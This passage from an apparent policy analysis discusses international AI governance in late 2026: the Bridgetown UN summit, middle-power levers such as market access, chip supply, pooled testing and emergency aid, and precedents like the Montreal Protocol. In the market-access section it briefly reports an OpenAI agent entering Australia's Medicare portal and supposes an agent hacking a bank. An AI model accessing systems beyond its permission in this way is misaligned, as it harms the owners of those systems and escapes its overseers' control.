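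In the declaration's third point, the three leaders stressed state consent and the immunity of officials, and said that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. Governments that hold this view seem unlikely to agree to outside support against AI-enabled coups, since it would mean letting foreigners judge whether a president is misusing AI against his own parliament.

As of 4 December, Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the UN General Assembly had an informal plenary planned for 15 December. Trump and Xi have yet to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, among other things, according to AsiaOne. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). A written version of the military pledge, or a list of incidents the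 channel covers, would be much better evidence of progress than another friendly meeting.

#### Bridgetown and the United Nations

The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers excluded military uses of AI and planned no negotiated outcome. At the end, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to start discussing an AI Risk Management Framework, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wants the framework to cover common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise meet the standards.

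Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister said the summit had heeded the Call for Control. But the framework would require much less of states than the institution the Call proposed. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said before the summit that the framework was neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. The US government should find this easier to tolerate, but nobody would have to stop a dangerous project. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to take the framework further.

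The UN has two other AI bodies in operation. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI held its second meeting alongside the summit, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in July, and Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a discussion on AI. These bodies give small states information and a chance to speak, which those states often lack, but cannot make the leading powers accept limits.

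### What middle powers could do without them

Middle powers, states with significant economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead frontier AI development, can act without waiting for the United States and China. They could set conditions for selling AI in their markets, use their place in the chip supply chain, test models together, and help each other in emergencies. These measures would partly protect them and might change what the leading powers stand to gain by racing.

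#### Market access

Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they could enter a market. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. The market condition is only a suggestion, but it could put strong pressure on AI companies if the EU adopted it, because few would want to lose all their European customers. A group of countries could demand independent testing and prompt warning of incidents in return for access to all their markets.

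Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants sales of AI models to be conditional on buyers having a "kill switch" that would let them cut off a supplier's models in an emergency. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and little bargaining power alone, but a supplier could hardly refuse thirty governments that set the same condition.

Conditions of sale do not apply to models that developers do not sell. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal used an internal model, so Australia could not have stopped it by cancelling a contract. Mottley also agreed that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. Liability suits such a case better than a kill switch, though Barbados would still have to collect the money from a foreign company. Market rules also do little to control free models, because anyone can download published weights, and Chinese developers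 publish the weights of many of their models.

The United States could retaliate with tariffs or forbid its companies to accept the conditions. European ministries that already relied on American AI might then be harmed before the companies were. Conditions on market access are therefore better suited to securing tests and warnings, which require little of a developer, than to making it abandon its next model.

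#### Chip supply

If the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea refused to supply any country that trained AI above an agreed limit, the penalty could make racing unattractive even to a government that valued victory at 5.

The chip suppliers would have to apply the penalty to both the United States and China. If they denied chips only to China, they would punish it whether or not it raced, and would improve the United States' chance of winning. Washington's November chip rule has this problem. But suppliers that rely on the United States for their defence are unlikely to deny it chips. Of the four suppliers, only the Netherlands was among the Call's first signatories.

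A cut-off would also leave both powers with the chips they already had, and invite retaliation. China suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times. China could impose a similar ban on a chipmaking coalition. Registering new chips at the factory would be less provocative, though the American companies that design them would probably have to cooperate.

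#### Pooled evaluation and mutual aid

Most countries cannot properly test the AI they buy. Call signatories could share test methods, computers and specialists if each paid for part of a joint programme. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that a UN-backed network for building AI capacity already has 27 centres in five regions. Guterres has proposed a global fund for this work.

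American and Chinese laboratories often lack evaluators who speak African languages or Caribbean creoles, and small countries could provide them. A brief from the UN's scientific panel finds that models perform much worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including these. A group of such evaluators could test any released model without its developer's permission, but not an unreleased model or one that a foreign army used in secret.

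Emergency help would meet a more immediate need. Citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, Gill said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams between them and low-income countries have six. Norway could send specialists to a hospital in Kenya without any decision by the US government. They could repair its systems and preserve the evidence, but they would still need the developer's records to trace the cause.

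Mutual aid is the part of a middle-power coalition most likely to work, because members would control most of what they promised each other. It would do much less about the AI race, since faster repairs in Kenya, for example, would not make it safer for the United States to hold back while China continues.

### States that stay outside

Any agreement would have to decide what to do about states that did not join. The proposals range from friendly persuasion to force.

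| Approach | Treatment of a state outside | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | It can sign whenever it likes | It loses nothing by staying out |
| Macron's market condition | Its companies must accept the principles to sell abroad | It can still build AI for its own use |
| Belfield's chip agreement | It gets no large supplies of advanced chips until it complies | The United States designs most of the chips |
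| Intelsat-style project | It gets cheap, limited access if it stops training frontier models | It has no vote and could lose access |
| Draft halt from Scher and colleagues | If it builds forbidden AI, others may sabotage or bomb the hardware | Against a nuclear power, this could start a war |

Katzke and Futerman reject the use of air strikes as ordinary enforcement. They think the danger of conflict would be enough to stop a state once its leaders understood the risks of superintelligence. That might be true of a government that agreed with Katzke and Futerman about those risks, but such a government would probably have joined anyway.

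The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a good precedent for using rewards and penalties to persuade smaller states to join an agreement. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. They also gave poorer members ten more years to comply and later set up a fund to help them. Every UN member eventually joined. An AI agreement could similarly offer testing, emergency help and access to chips to countries that accepted its rules, and refuse large chip shipments to those that did not.

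The comparison with the Montreal Protocol fails for the leading AI powers. The United States supported the protocol, and industry could develop substitutes for the chemicals it restricted. No substitute would give the United States or China the power they might hope to gain from superintelligence, and other states could not easily penalise either of them.

Treaties can achieve a lot without the great powers. Canada and Norway helped lead the campaign for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which more than 160 states joined without the United States, China or Russia. But Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania later left the treaty, and Finland followed soon after, in January 2026. All four feared Russia and wanted the option of using mines. Finland, Estonia and Latvia were among the first to sign the Call for Control. Their withdrawal from the mine ban suggests that they would also leave an AI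 agreement if it weakened their defences and left Russia unconstrained. Aid that replaced some of the lost protection might keep them in.

The United States and China could also make a deal that excludes everyone else. Other countries would benefit if the deal prevented a disastrous race, but they would have no say in its rules or in when it ended. They already have reason to avoid committing to either side. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations in July, mainly in the Global South, while Washington has been asking its own partners to choose between American and Chinese initiatives. A coalition of middle powers from both groups could at least ask for warnings, a share in testing and a vote on any rule that applied to its members. Its bargaining power would be greatest while Washington and Beijing still needed its markets, minerals or chip factories.
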